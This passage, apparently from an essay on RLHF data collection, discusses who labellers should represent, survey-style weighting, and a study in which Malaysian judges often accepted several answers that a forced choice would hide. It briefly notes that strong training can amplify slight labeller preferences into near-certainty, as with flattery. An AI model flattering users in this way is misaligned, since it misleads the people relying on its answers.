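Coyne classes InstructGPT's labellers as stand-ins, because OpenAI picked people who agreed with its researchers. Anthropic's 2022 workers are closer to witnesses, because the company let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Either arrangement can make sense, but it is a mistake to mix them, for instance by dismissing labellers who disagree with the researchers and then claiming that the rest represent the public. Coyne warns that a company could use such a claim to shift responsibility for the model's behaviour onto people who never controlled it.

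Coyne recommends deciding separately for each quality whose judgment to use. A company can set its chatbot's tone by its own taste. A question about a drug dose needs people who know about drugs, and a question about offensiveness needs a sample of the community. On this view, people with authority should decide whether a chatbot takes a position on a disputed election.

Current paid labelling is badly suited to giving anyone that authority. Coyne's conditions are a representative group and a developer that agrees to be bound by it. Paid labelling meets neither condition when labellers don't know which company they work for and can lose the job for unusual answers. Kirk and colleagues say of projects like their own that taking part does little unless developers listen, and that the people who give feedback rarely share in the profits.

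Recruiting for a community's views is easier, because pollsters have done it for decades. Xu and colleagues suggest borrowing their methods: define the population, set quotas for each group, and weight the labels afterwards to correct any remaining imbalance. If people over 65 are 20% of a product's users but 5% of its labellers, each of their labels should get a weight of 4 and everyone else's a weight of 0.84. Weighting can't represent a group that has no labellers, and if the 5% is only two people, it quadruples the influence of their individual quirks.

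### When several answers are acceptable

Even a perfectly representative sample can give a misleading result if people can choose only one answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, illustrate this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A Malaysian might accept either year, but a forced choice records one as better and the other as worse.

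The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 prompts about local life. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the approval of two or more judges. Keeping only one answer for those prompts would have discarded another that most of the judges accepted.

Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence that different cultural and historical viewpoints make different answers valid. Their written examples support that for some prompts, but the 79% figure doesn't, because a high acceptance rate would produce a similar figure whatever the participants' reasons. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers.

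This objection does not undermine the simpler finding that participants accepted almost two answers out of three on average, which a forced choice would have hidden.

The harm from the hiding depends on what the developer does next. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and an ordinary one still scores the losing answer. If labellers split evenly between 1957 and 1963, the two answers get about the same score. The damage comes when labellers slightly favour one answer and strong training turns that preference into near-certainty, as can happen with flattery.

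A developer can find these cases by also asking labellers, in each comparison, whether the answer they didn't choose is acceptable. If it is, the developer can train the model to keep using both answers, or to give both years and explain the difference. An ordinary comparison loses no information when labellers say the other answer is unacceptable.
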